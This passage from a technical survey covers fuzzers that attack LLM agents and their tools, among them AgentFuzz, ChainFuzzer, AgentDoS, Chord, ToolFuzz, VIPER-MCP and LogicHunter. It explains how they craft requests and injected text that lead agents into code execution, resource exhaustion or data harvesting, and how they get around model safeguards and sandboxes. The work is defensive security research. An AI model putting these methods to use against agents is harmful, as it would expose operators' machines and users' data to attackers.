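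Liu and colleagues, who built a fuzzer called AgentFuzz, found that agent developers often depend on the model in this way. Developers of ordinary software restrict in code what may reach a dangerous function, but agent developers tend to instruct the model to reject risky requests. Liu and colleagues exploited a flaw in Microsoft's TaskWeaver even though it had such an instruction. They confirmed by hand that all 34 flaws they found were exploitable. For 14 of them they had to get past the model's restrictions with known techniques, and for five they had to escape a sandbox. Two flaws required both, so 17 required neither.

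This kind of flaw should be fixed in the tool, whether or not tool abuse deserves its own category. A tool filter would not help here, because the invoice task may need `run_script`. That tool exists to run scripts, and no check in its code can reliably tell a good script from a bad one. But the operator decides what a script can reach, and adding up invoices requires neither a network connection nor the user's other files. Many tools don't need a dangerous function at all. For example, a calculator tool can use a library function that only does arithmetic instead of one that executes any Python code.

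### How AgentFuzz reaches a sink

AgentFuzz combines an analysis of the agent's source code with repeated runs of the agent:

1. A static analysis, which reads the code without running it, finds every place where the agent calls a function from a fixed list of sinks. The list covers functions that run commands, execute code, fetch web addresses, fill in templates or query databases.
2. From each sink, the analysis works backward through the functions that call it and collects their names. It often has to stop at the tool, because the agent chooses tools while it is running and the code contains no fixed link to them.
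3. A language model infers from the names what the tool is for, and writes a request that should lead the agent to use it. This request is the first seed.
4. The agent carries out the request while AgentFuzz records which functions run, and AgentFuzz scores the seed.
5. AgentFuzz alters the seed with the highest score and runs the agent again, until a run reaches the sink or five minutes have passed.
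6. Once a run reaches the sink, AgentFuzz puts a harmless test text into the part of the request that ends up there. The oracle reports a flaw if the test text arrives as part of the code, command or query.

The score combines meaning with distance in the code. With the weights that Liu and colleagues used, it is:

score = 0.5 × meaning + 0.5 / distance − 0.2 × (selections of this seed) − 0.1 × (selections of this call chain)

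To score the meaning, a language model compares the functions that ran with the chain of calls leading to the sink and rates the match from 0 to 10. The distance is the number of steps in the code between the sink and the nearest point the run reached. If the analysis can't find a route, the distance counts as infinite and the second term is zero.

Suppose `run_script` accepts only scripts that begin with a certain header, and two seeds target its sink. The first is a request to add two numbers with a script. The assistant calls the right tool but fails the header check, two steps from the sink, and the model rates the match at 9. The seed scores 4.5 + 0.25 = 4.75. The second is a request for a script from the shared drive. The assistant calls `search_files`, and the analysis finds no route from there to the sink. With a match of 4, this seed scores 2. AgentFuzz picks the first seed. Each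 pick lowers that seed's score by 0.3 and lowers the score of the second seed, which shares its call chain, by 0.1. If no better seed appeared, AgentFuzz would pick the first one 14 times before trying the second.

Distance has little influence with these weights. The difference between being one step from the sink and having no known route is 0.5 points, the same effect as one point on the ten-point scale for meaning. TrustProbe, the fuzzer for malicious skills, gives equal weight to distance and the match with the task.

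### Changing the request and the argument

In one popular agent, AgentFuzz found the sink inside a tool that searches documents and checks the user's permissions. If the tool's argument contained a certain keyword, the code executed part of the argument as Python. The developers have since fixed this. A successful request had to make the model choose this tool over two similar search tools and get the keyword into the argument. AgentFuzz has a separate mutator for each requirement.

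The functionality mutator is a language model that reads the trace, identifies which words led the agent to the wrong tool, and rewrites the request. It keeps a history of its attempts on each seed, with their scores, so it can avoid repeating mistakes.

The argument mutator starts from the first condition in the tool's code that the run failed to meet. It executes the code with real values while recording how each value depends on the tool's arguments. Z3, the solver that PDoctor uses for its ordering puzzles, then finds an argument that would meet the condition. For the header check in the example, that would be a string that begins with the header.

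AgentFuzz can't write to the tool directly, so it has to get this string into the request. It finds the longest substring shared by the request and the tool's old argument, and replaces it in the request with the new value. This works because models usually copy data from a request unchanged. If the model paraphrased the data, the mutator would have little to match.

AgentFuzz uses another model call to choose the mutator. It favours the functionality mutator when the run never came near the path to the sink, because no argument can reach the sink while the agent is calling the wrong tool.

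### Results on 20 applications

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents that people can use through a web service, all running on GPT-4o. The agents contained 828 calls to functions on the list of sinks. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents: 13 let attackers execute code, 10 let attackers make the server fetch an address they chose, five involved system commands, four database queries and two templates. The model calls cost at most $6.90 per agent on average.

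The paper also reports an average of 122 minutes to find a flaw, which is the total time of 69 hours divided by 34 flaws. That total is almost exactly 828 sinks times the five-minute limit, so the average is a poor measure of how quickly AgentFuzz finds a flaw that exists.

Liu and colleagues also ran versions of AgentFuzz with one part removed or replaced:

| Version | Flaws found |
| --- | --- |
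| Complete | 34 |
| Seeds chosen by distance alone | 27 |
| Seeds chosen at random | 26 |
| No mutation | 25 |
| First seeds taken from older scanners | 19 |

The initial seeds alone exposed 25 of the 34 flaws, a pattern similar to that in AgentVigil and TrustProbe. Mutation exposed nine more when AgentFuzz chose seeds by its full score, but only one more when it chose them at random. AgentFuzz didn't test a score that used meaning without distance, so the experiment doesn't show whether distance helped.

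AgentFuzz probably missed some flaws beyond the 34 it found. Liu and colleagues examined a random sample of 83 sinks that it had not reported. In 78 cases the user couldn't influence what reached the sink, and in four the code checked the input strictly enough to prevent an attack. The remaining sink had a real flaw, which AgentFuzz missed because it tests single requests. The agent stored the attacker's text after one message and executed it only after a second message in the same chat.

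If one in 83 is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws and found roughly 34 of 44, or 77%. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single case, but it is more informative than the paper's figure of 97%, which means only that AgentFuzz found 34 of the 35 flaws the researchers already knew about.

### What the 33-fold gain in precision compares

According to the abstract, AgentFuzz is 33 times more precise than the best earlier approach, LLMSmith. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are real flaws. LLMSmith searches the code for any chain of calls from a function that users can reach to a sink. It reported 342 chains in the same 20 agents, of which ten were real flaws, a precision of 2.92%. All 34 of AgentFuzz's reports were real, a precision of 100%.

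Most of this difference comes from how the tools work. AgentFuzz reports a flaw only after its test text has reached the sink, so it has little chance to raise a false alarm. LLMSmith is a static scanner, so it lists possible flaws for someone to check. Its 332 false reports average about 17 per application, which is tedious but feasible to review.

The number of flaws found is a more useful comparison: AgentFuzz found 34 and LLMSmith found 10. Part of that lead comes from AgentFuzz's longer list of sinks. LLMSmith checks for only three functions, which accounts for 16 of the 25 flaws it missed. The other nine were at functions on its list, but it couldn't trace the calls that led to them. LLMSmith therefore found ten of the 19 flaws at the functions it checks for, and its developers could catch more by extending the list.

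### Chains of tools in ChainFuzzer

AgentFuzz would have trouble with an attack that passes through several tools. Suppose the office assistant uses another tool, `save_file`, to save the supplier's script to the shared drive before running it. Testing `save_file` alone would show only that it writes files, and testing `run_script` alone wouldn't show how a supplier's text could reach it.

ChainFuzzer, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, searches for such chains backward. It first marks a tool as a sink tool if something in the tool's input can influence a dangerous call in its code. A tool that always runs the same fixed command doesn't qualify. Then it looks for tools that could supply the sink tool's input, and for tools that could supply theirs, using two kinds of dependency:

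- A direct dependency exists when one tool returns something that another accepts as an argument. `read_mail` returns text and `run_script` accepts text, so ChainFuzzer would connect them.
- A stored dependency exists when one tool saves data that another can read or execute later, as with `save_file` and `run_script`.

These rules connect far too many tools, because many tools accept and return text. A language model therefore discards chains that no realistic task would involve, such as one that summarises a document and then creates a database index. Across 20 agents with 998 tools, ChainFuzzer found 199 sink tools and kept 2,388 chains, an average of 12 per sink tool. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of these chains by hand and found that every link was a real dependency in 183. They did not measure how many real chains the search missed.

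ChainFuzzer next has to make the agent follow a chain. A language model writes a request that leads the agent through the tools step by step, and ChainFuzzer compares the resulting trace with the chain. The agent may have skipped a step, used the wrong value, chosen another tool or stopped to ask for permission. ChainFuzzer turns the difference into a short list of requirements and edits only the part of the request where the run went wrong. For example, if the agent tried to run a script it had never saved, the new request would tell it to save the script first. A request is ready when the agent has followed the chain in five consecutive runs.

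Wu and colleagues tested the repair on 200 chains, with ten runs each. It raised the share of runs that followed the chain from 27% to 95%, and the share of requests that worked five times in a row from 9.5% to 92.5%. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, so a fairly recent model still needed this much guidance.

In the last stage, ChainFuzzer places a test text at the start of the chain and checks whether it has an effect at the sink. If the model's safeguards block the text, ChainFuzzer varies it and tries again. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 agents. It would have confirmed 132 without varying blocked texts, and it found only 96 without repairing requests. Without searching for chains, it missed the 302 flaws that needed several tools.

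### A malicious user or outside content

In AgentFuzz's threat model, the attacker is the agent's own user. This makes sense for a service on a shared server, where one user could steal the operator's keys or other people's data. The threat is less serious for an assistant on the user's own computer, because users who trick it into running a script could usually have run the script themselves. AgentFuzz never plants text in outside content, so it did not test whether the supplier's mail could trigger any of the 34 flaws. Some of the sinks may be reachable through that mail, but the supplier would have to influence the same argument without controlling the request.

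ChainFuzzer covers both cases. Malicious users triggered 225 of the flaws it found, and outside content triggered 140. Outside content was the more common route only for flaws that make the agent fetch a URL (53 cases, versus 44 from malicious users), probably because web pages contain many links for the agent to follow.

The 140 flaws are the ones that matter most for the office assistant, but they depend on an assumption about the user. ChainFuzzer writes the user's request itself and repairs it until the agent follows the chain reliably. A malicious user could do the same, but a supplier can't write the request and must hope that an innocent user asks for something that leads through the same tools in the same order. The tests show that harmful text can travel the whole chain once somebody has made such a request. They don't measure how often real users make one, which Wu and colleagues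 could have explored by running ordinary requests and counting how many followed a dangerous chain.

Some of the 225 other flaws may not be flaws in every setting. For system commands, ChainFuzzer records a success when the attacker's text influences a command that reaches the sink. In 82 findings of this kind, the attacker was a malicious user. A tool built to run its user's commands may be working as intended when it runs one. It becomes tool abuse if the operator meant to deny users access to the machine, so the tester needs a statement of what the operator has authorised before calling it a flaw.

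### Counting flaws and confirming them

ChainFuzzer reported more than ten times as many flaws as AgentFuzz, although their tests shared 13 applications and used the same list of sinks.

| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model in the tested agents | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
| Flaws reported | 34 | 365 |
| Flaws that need one tool | Not given | 63 |
| How flaws count as distinct | At most one per sink | No definition |
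| CVE numbers | 23 | None reported |

AgentFuzz stops working on a sink after its first success, so it can't count one sink twice. Wu and colleagues call their 365 flaws unique without defining the term. They can't mean one flaw per sink tool, since there were only 199 sink tools. Some tools may contain several dangerous calls, or the count may include several chains that lead to the same call.

The choice matters to a developer because if ten chains end at the same line of `run_script`, a single repair there could fix ten reported flaws. But if the repair has to happen earlier, for instance by preventing `save_file` from storing scripts that came by email, each chain may need its own. A tester could avoid the ambiguity by reporting both the number of chains and the number of distinct sinks.

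Efficiency figures also depend on how distinct flaws are counted. ChainFuzzer found three flaws per million tokens, and AgentFuzz found about 2.5, based on Liu and colleagues' average of 0.69 million tokens per agent. If both token totals cover the same kinds of model calls, the two tools are about equally efficient, and a stricter definition of a distinct flaw could put AgentFuzz ahead.

Outside confirmation is also uneven. Liu and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the developers, and the paper's table lists 23 with a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though another passage gives 27. A CVE number shows that somebody outside the team has registered the flaw, but the maintainer may not have reproduced or repaired it. The paper doesn't state how many maintainers confirmed a flaw, and it notes that some repairs were still under way.

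Wu and colleagues report no CVE numbers, and no contact with the maintainers or confirmation from them. The flaws they found did pass an automatic oracle, and they describe each one as reproducible. But the 365 is the team's own count, so it would be premature to compare it with AgentFuzz's 34 as if both measured the same thing.

### Requests that exhaust memory or disk space

A tool can also cause damage without executing anything from the attacker. AgentDoS, the directed fuzzer from *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looks for requests that use up an agent's memory or disk space until it stops responding. In its threat model, the attacker is a remote user of the agent's web service.

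AgentDoS treats an operation that stores data as the sink, and first determines how long the data stays:

| How long the data stays | What an attacker has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Until the current request ends | Use up the resource with one request |
| Until the chat session ends | Send many requests in the same session |
| Permanently | Send requests over any number of sessions |

One of the tested agents downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. A 30-second time limit keeps each download to roughly 300 MB, and another limit caps the number of messages in a session. But the agent never deletes the files, so a thousand downloads spread over many sessions would occupy about 300 GB despite both limits. A fuzzer that tested only one request or one session would miss this problem.

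AgentDoS first checks the code for whether the agent deletes the data and whether a size limit applies. It then generates requests much as AgentFuzz does, and one mutator rewrites them until a run reaches the storing operation. A second mutator then tries to make each request use more memory or disk. Its feedback is the share of the machine's memory or disk that the request takes up.

AgentDoS measures that share differently depending on how long the data stays. Suppose a request raises memory use from 4 GB to 12 GB on a machine with 16 GB, and memory use then falls back to 4 GB. If the data only has to last for one request, AgentDoS uses the peak, and the request scores (12 − 4) / 16 × 100 = 50. If the data would have to build up over many requests, AgentDoS counts only the increase that remains after the request, so the score is zero.

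*Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 15 CVE numbers so far for the 36 flaws that AgentDoS found. AgentFuzz found only three of the 38 flaws in the benchmark, but it was designed to find a different kind of flaw. AgentDoS's oracle is nearly as simple as a crash oracle, because it only checks whether the agent still responds. But AgentDoS covers only memory and disk space, so it would miss an attack that runs up the bill for model calls as long as the agent kept answering.

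Size limits can also block legitimate work. If the operator allows only a few downloads, the agent may be unable to finish a literature review. Deleting files at the end of each session would stop the slow accumulation without restricting what a single task can use.

### What access to the source code demands

All three fuzzers need the agent's source code, and someone has to prepare each agent by hand. For AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues added the recording code to every agent and specified the web address where it accepts requests. For AgentDoS, a person must identify the functions that handle a message and delete a session. If how long data stays can't be determined from the code, a person has to run the agent to find out.

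An outsider therefore cannot use this method to test a commercial assistant. The assistant's operator can, and anyone, including an attacker, can use it on an open-source agent. *VeriGrey* logs tool calls instead, which takes less preparation.

Even with full access, static analysis can miss routes or report ones that don't exist, because Python agents often choose which function to call only at run time. AgentFuzz partly avoids this problem because it runs the agent, which makes the link during execution, so it needs only a request that leads the model to choose the right tool. However, it can't find a flaw at a function that is missing from its list of sinks. The list names functions in Python packages, so an agent in another language would need a new list and new recording code.

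Access to the fuzzers also varies. Liu and colleagues published AgentFuzz's code. Anyone can get the 20 test applications from the *Autonomy Comes with Costs* archive, but only researchers who pass a review can get AgentDoS. Wu and colleagues announce a public release of ChainFuzzer, but the paper has a placeholder where the link should be.

Operators can act on the findings without running any of these tools. Wu and colleagues recommend checks at the sink, such as a list of permitted web addresses, or a fixed command with a few validated arguments in place of free text. They also suggest that tools exchange only data labelled with the tool that produced it and whether it came from outside. `run_script` could then reject anything that came from an email. The label survives only if the data bypasses the model, for example as a reference to a saved file. If the model copies the supplier's script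 into a new tool call, `run_script` receives only text that the model wrote, without the label.

### Tools that harvest or alter other tools' data

AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and AgentDoS all assume that an agent's tools may have security flaws but aren't malicious. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues (NDSS security conference, February 2026), assumes that one of the tools is malicious. Such a tool could plausibly get in because developers often import whole bundles of tools from public collections, where almost anyone can contribute.

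The hostile tool doesn't have to break into the others. It claims to do something useful just before or after another tool runs, and the model calls it for that reason. For the office assistant, it might be a tool that claims to check recipients' addresses before `send_mail` runs. The model passes it the address, and perhaps the message too if the tool's description asks for it. The tool can then do one of two things:

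- It can harvest the data, by sending the message to its maker.
- It can pollute the data, by returning a different address, which the assistant then uses.

`send_mail` may have no bugs, and the agent has permission to make every call. A source-to-sink analysis of the benign tools would find nothing.

Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to test how easily this works. For each target tool, Chord writes a hostile companion tool and a set of suitable user requests, then gives both tools to a test agent. It runs five rounds with the companion before the target and five with it after. If too few rounds succeed, Chord rewrites the companion's description and tries again. Two more sets of tests check whether the companion can harvest or pollute data.

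The scanner ran on 66 tools from two popular collections, LangChain and Llama-Index. Li and colleagues had gathered 281, but left out those that required payment or a complicated set-up. The model called the hostile companion for 50 of the 66 tools. The companion harvested data from 48 and polluted the data of 45. These last two results are 72% and 68% of all 66 tools, according to the paper's table, although its introduction presents them as shares of the hijacked tools. Of the 50 hijacked tools, 96% had data harvested and 90% had data polluted.

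A tool counts as hijacked after a single success in either position, which is a lenient standard. A companion with only a 10% chance of success in each of ten rounds would succeed at least once 65% of the time. Most of the hijacks were much more reliable than that. When the companion came before the target, at least half of the hijacked tools in each collection were hijacked in all five rounds. Pollution was less reliable, and half of the affected tools were polluted in at least two of five rounds.

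The companion for a share-price tool offers to look up a company's stock symbol, and the model tended to call it even when the model could supply the symbol itself. In one run, the companion changed a request for Netflix's share price into a request for Nike's. The harvested data included home addresses, document contents and searches about medical questions.

Li and colleagues call the 50 targets vulnerable, but the targets' maintainers can do little about it. Simplifying a tool's input leaves fewer ways to present a hostile companion tool as helpful, though the companion can also be described as checking the output. The weakness is in how the agent chooses tools and what data it passes to them, so the agent's developer has to fix it, for instance by limiting which data each tool may receive. Chord doesn't require the agent's source code, only that both tools can be loaded into the agent,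 so a developer could run the same test on a new bundle of tools before adding it.

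## Fuzzing tool descriptions, tool servers and agent frameworks

The hostile companion tools in Chord's tests had descriptions written to attract calls, but an honest developer's careless description can also mislead an agent and cause a failure. In that case, the agent plans well and picks the right tool, then fills in an argument that the tool's code interprets differently.

### A date that the tool misreads

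Suppose the description of `search_files` reads "Finds documents on the shared drive. Arguments: query, since." It doesn't give the date format. To find invoices from Monday, 5 October 2026 onward, the assistant writes 10/05/2026, with the month first. The code reads the day first, so it searches from 10 May. The assistant receives five months of invoices, adds them up correctly and mails the accountant a total that is far too high.

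The call raised no error, and every amount came from a real invoice. If the code had rejected the date, the assistant could probably have tried another format.

A description can also be wrong. If a tool is described as filtering by the date a document arrived, but the code uses the date of the last change, the total will include an old invoice that somebody reopened this week. A description can also omit a limit. If the tool returns at most ten documents and the description doesn't mention this, the eleventh invoice will be missing from the total.

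The model usually can't discover these faults beforehand, because it never sees the tool's code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions on 10,831 public tool servers. A description gave the wrong meaning for an argument on 3,449 servers (32%), and descriptions of the returned values were missing on 3,093 (29%).

They also altered descriptions to see how this affected a model's choice of tool. Problems with the stated purpose had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%). When equivalent servers competed, the model chose the one with a good description 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These experiments measured which tool the model chose, so they don't show how often a wrong description leads to a wrong argument.

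### How ToolFuzz tests a description

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) searches for ordinary requests that an agent gets wrong because of a tool's description. It searches for runtime errors and wrong answers separately.

For runtime errors, it generates argument values with Faker, a library of realistic names, dates and addresses. A language model turns the values into requests a user might make, and the agent carries them out. For `search_files`, a request might be for invoices "since last Tuesday". The oracle is whether the tool raises an error.

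Wrong answers raise no error, so ToolFuzz compares what the agent does with several versions of the same request:

1. A language model writes a request with blanks and fills each blank with synonyms, such as "this week", "the current week" and "the week that began on Monday".
2. The agent carries out every version, and ToolFuzz records the tool's arguments and results.
3. ToolFuzz checks whether the arguments are identical, since all the versions mean the same thing.
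4. It checks whether the results are identical.
5. A language model answers the requests itself, and the most common answer becomes the expected one. A judge model then rates the agent's replies from 1 to 10 for similarity to that answer, with 5 as the threshold.

ToolFuzz reports a fault only if all three checks fail. This reduces false alarms, because searches for "invoice" and "invoices" are different arguments that may both work. But ToolFuzz also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time. If the assistant writes 10/05/2026 for every version, the arguments agree and the first check passes. Comparing the result with the expected answer can't catch such errors while the other checks must fail too, although Milev and colleagues present it as a remedy for them.

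The expected answer is also hard to obtain for private data, since a model cannot predict which invoices are on the company's drive. Milev and colleagues found the majority answer sufficient in most cases, even for some tools that access private data. Planting invoices with known amounts would be more reliable for the office assistant.

Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 they wrote themselves. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write test requests directly, either from the tool's description alone or from the description and source code.

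| Method | Requests tried for runtime errors | Distinct runtime errors | Confirmed wrong answers | False alarms about answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with the description | 28,824 | 38 | 11 | 113 |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 20,440 | 42 | 15 | 163 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 622 | 534 |

All three methods found about the same number of runtime errors, but ToolFuzz needed far fewer requests. Its advantage was much larger in finding wrong answers, although 46% of its reports were false positives. The abstract's description of this rate as low is true only in comparison with the other two methods, whose rates were 91% and 92%.

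The 622 confirmed wrong answers are also counted per request, and many may share a cause. In the runtime test, 999 failing requests produced 41 distinct errors.

One fault closely resembles the one in `search_files`. A user asked for papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology, and the agent put "2020" among the search terms for PubMed, a medical database. The search returned a paper from September 2024, because PubMed needs a special syntax for dates and the tool's description didn't mention it. After Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, the agent found a paper from November 2020.

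They then had a language model rewrite descriptions, using ToolFuzz's failed requests as examples, and tested agents on tasks with automatic checks. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Tools | Original description | Rewritten from the description alone | Rewritten with ToolFuzz's examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command line | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
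| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

Rewriting a description without any test results already helped, especially for file management. The failed requests added between three and five points.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get tools and their descriptions from third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is a common interface for this. If the shared drive's provider offers `search_files` through an MCP server, any compatible agent can use it without custom code.

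The host is the application that contains the model, and it runs one client for each server. When a session starts, the client fetches the list of tools from its server. The agent loop then works as usual, except that the client passes each tool call to the server, which runs the tool's code.

The Model Context Protocol standardises the format of a tool call, but it does not ensure that a tool's description matches its code or that the tool has only the permissions it needs. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) points out that a server can compile and start normally yet break the protocol's rules once running. Testers therefore need to run the server to find such faults.

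### Fuzzers for MCP servers

A tester can call a server's tools directly or through an agent. Direct calls are faster and need no model, but they may include arguments that an agent would never send.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sends its test requests through an agent. It looks for source-to-sink flaws much as AgentFuzz does, with the same two kinds of mutator. It first analyses the code to link each suspected flaw to the specific tool the agent has to call. In each round, it writes four versions of the request in different styles, runs them all, and keeps the best one.

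VIPER-MCP's oracle monitors the dangerous functions and records whether the attacker's text reaches them. For their large scan, Sun and colleagues also required a visible effect, such as a changed file. They don't count tools whose purpose is to run commands, which avoids the doubt about some of ChainFuzzer's findings. The scan covered 39,884 open-source repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one per 376 repositories. Of these flaws, 67 had CVE numbers at the time of publication. VIPER-MCP looks for only three kinds of flaw, so servers with no reported flaws aren't necessarily safe.

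Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 safe ones. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers, while the others missed 64% and 73%. But VIPER-MCP had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed ten of the other 63, or 16%. That is still much lower than the other scanners' overall miss rates, though the gap on those 63 servers could be different.

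*Exposed by Design* (2026) tests live servers on the internet. Its fuzzer sends a prepared set of values to each tool and looks for failures such as error messages that reveal internal code, or tool definitions that change without notice. Of 640 confirmed servers, 414 went through the full test, and 68 vulnerabilities received entries in GitHub's public list of security advisories. This rate, about one per six fully tested servers, isn't comparable to the much lower rate in the VIPER-MCP scan, because *Exposed by Design* covers more kinds of failure and doesn't require an agent to trigger them.

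The protocol's messages are another target. *MCPGuard* (2026) tests the software development kits (SDKs) that programmers use to build clients and servers. It derives constraints from the specification and counts a failure when an SDK accepts a message or action that breaks one. mcp-server-fuzzer, a small open-source fuzzer listed on Ecosyste.ms, varies both protocol messages and tool arguments.

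Counts of known MCP vulnerabilities depend heavily on how researchers filter the records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and kept 24, which affect servers, clients and SDKs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started from 116 records and kept 35, even though it included only open-source servers. Both searches date from February 2026. A fuzzer that rediscovers every flaw on one list could therefore miss flaws on the other.

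### How LogicHunter tests agent frameworks

The framework below the tools is a library that handles work such as parsing the model's tool calls and storing its memory. A bug in the framework can affect every agent built on it. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, July 2026) tests the frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI.

These frameworks are written in Python, so they signal errors by raising exceptions, which the surrounding code can handle, and rarely crash the way a C program does. An exception may reveal a bug, or it may be the correct response to bad input. Most exceptions caused by random input are correct responses, because the frameworks check the type and structure of their data before using it.

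LogicHunter therefore aims to generate inputs that are valid by construction. It reads each function's types and documentation and collects examples of the function's use from real projects. A language model combines these into a short program that calls the function, and another repairs programs that fail to run. A mutator then creates unusual but permitted cases, for instance by using boundary values or changing the order of calls.

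LogicHunter also adds probes, which check that a function does what it should. In one test, it stored the same fact twice in LlamaIndex's graph store, and the probe checked for a single copy but found two. The code stored facts as lists but looked for duplicates among tuples, and in Python a list never equals a tuple. No exception occurred, so the test would have passed without the probe.

A failed test may only mean that the language model's expected result was wrong. Of 40,362 generated tests, 11,181 failed. Software filtered out duplicate failures and those caused by errors in the tests' own code, which left 3,259 for a model-based judge.

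The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, can read the framework's code and documentation and run small experiments. It must investigate for several rounds before it gives a verdict. It counts a failure as a bug if the code is faulty, contradicts its documentation or corrupts data, but not if the test misuses the function or the input is undefined. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four independent sessions agree.

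Long and colleagues found 40 previously unknown bugs this way. Eight raised unexpected exceptions and 32 were silent.

| Framework | Functions and classes tested | Bugs reported | Confirmed by developers | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain | 302 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| LlamaIndex | 264 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| CrewAI | 46 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 612 | 40 | 30 | 26 |

The 40 bugs are distinct patterns of failure, which Long and colleagues trace to 32 root causes. Four other test generators reported no bugs, but they were at a disadvantage because two look for hard crashes, which rarely occur in these frameworks, and the other two mainly write tests to increase code coverage. When Long and colleagues applied their own judge to 506 failures from these tools and checked them by hand, they found one real bug, which LogicHunter had also found.

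Two developers labelled 1,000 distinct failures from LogicHunter's tests to measure the judge's accuracy. Only 28 were real bugs, so most of the failures were false leads even though the inputs were designed to be valid. The judge found about 20 of the real bugs (72%) and wrongly reported about two of the 972 harmless failures (a false-positive rate of 0.21%), so its precision was 91%.

The false-positive rate has to be this low because so few of the failures are real bugs. A simpler judge, which ran on the stronger GPT-5.2 but could not investigate, had a false-positive rate of 4.2%. At that rate, it raised about 41 false alarms for 17 real bugs, a precision of 29%. The four-session rule accounts for much of the difference. Without it, precision fell to 67%, while the share of bugs found rose to 86%.

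The judge did worse on 31 bugs that developers had already fixed. It recognised 61% of them, fewer than the simpler judges did. Long and colleagues explain that reproducing some of these bugs requires several components or an outside service, so the judge could not gather enough evidence. LogicHunter's tests have a similar limit because each focuses on one function.

### Which faults become tool abuse

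Most of these faults are ordinary software bugs, and they become tool abuse only if they lead to a call with an unauthorised effect.

| Fault | As an ordinary bug | As tool abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing date format | `search_files` returns old invoices, and the total is wrong | A tool that deletes old files misreads the date and deletes recent ones |
| Flaw in a tool server | An attacker exploits the server directly, without an agent | Text in an email leads the agent to make a call that triggers the flaw |
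| SDK accepts an invalid message | The session ends with an error | The message starts an action that the operator had ruled out |
| Framework bug | The memory contains the same fact twice | The framework corrupts a recipient's address, and the mail goes to a stranger |

VIPER-MCP's 106 findings are the clearest cases of tool abuse, because in each one an agent made the tool call and the call had a visible effect. The findings in *Exposed by Design* are real weaknesses in the servers, but a tester would have to reproduce each one through an agent to show that it can cause tool abuse.

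Only four of the 40 bugs LogicHunter found were in the code that parses tool calls and other model output. Long and colleagues list missing calls and corrupted arguments among the possible effects of these four. A missing call usually leaves a task unfinished, but a corrupted argument could send data to the wrong place. Bugs in agent memory could also affect later calls. For example, the duplicate facts might bias an agent that uses the graph store to choose its tools, though Long and colleagues did not measure this.

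ToolFuzz checks for errors and wrong answers, so it could miss a harmful effect if the agent's reply looked right. A developer could adapt it by replacing tools with mocks that record what would have changed, starting with the tools that delete, send or pay. The oracle would compare those changes with what the request allowed. If the request was to delete files from before October, the oracle would report any later file that the mock recorded as deleted, even if the agent made the same mistake with every wording of the request.

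## What a fuzzing campaign can and cannot establish

In a fuzzing campaign, the oracle reports a failure in some runs, usually a small minority. With an image library, failures and clean runs are both fairly easy to interpret, because a file that crashes the program once will usually crash it again. But an agent may ignore the same planted instruction four times and follow it the fifth time, so one clean run is weak evidence that the agent is safe, and one failure doesn't show how often it will fail.

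### Repeat runs

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 59 runs if the agent fails 5% of the time, and 299 if it fails 1% of the time.

| Chance of failure per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of at least one failure in 15 runs | Chance of at least one failure in 100 runs |
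| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 54% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 14% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5% | 10% |

Agent fuzzers can rarely devote that many runs to one injection task. *VeriGrey*'s campaigns allowed about 12, and an attack that works 5% of the time would fail in all 12 more often than not.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a campaign finds no failures. If 100 independent runs show no failure, the true rate is probably below about 3%, because at any higher rate a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound. At a 3% rate, an assistant that does 1,000 such tasks a week would still fail 30 times.

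The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always works and the rest never do. A tester who tries 100 random wordings has a 99% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Similarly, the 720 clean runs in the outside test of Claude Code's automatic permission check would give a bound of about 0.4%, which did not hold against one researcher's targeted attack. Many of those runs also repeated the same scenarios, so they were not 720 independent samples of what an attacker might do.

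Successful attacks need fresh runs too, because a fuzzer keeps the texts that scored best, and some of those scores are due to luck. Suppose it tries 100 texts five times each, and every text has a 20% chance of working on each run. About six will succeed in at least three of their five runs and look much stronger than the rest. If the tester runs those six again, their success rate will probably fall to about 20%.

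### One try or many

The last column of the table also shows why published attack success rates are hard to compare. An attack with a 1% chance of working per try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, so two accurate reports on the same agent could give 1% and 63%, depending on which rate they use.

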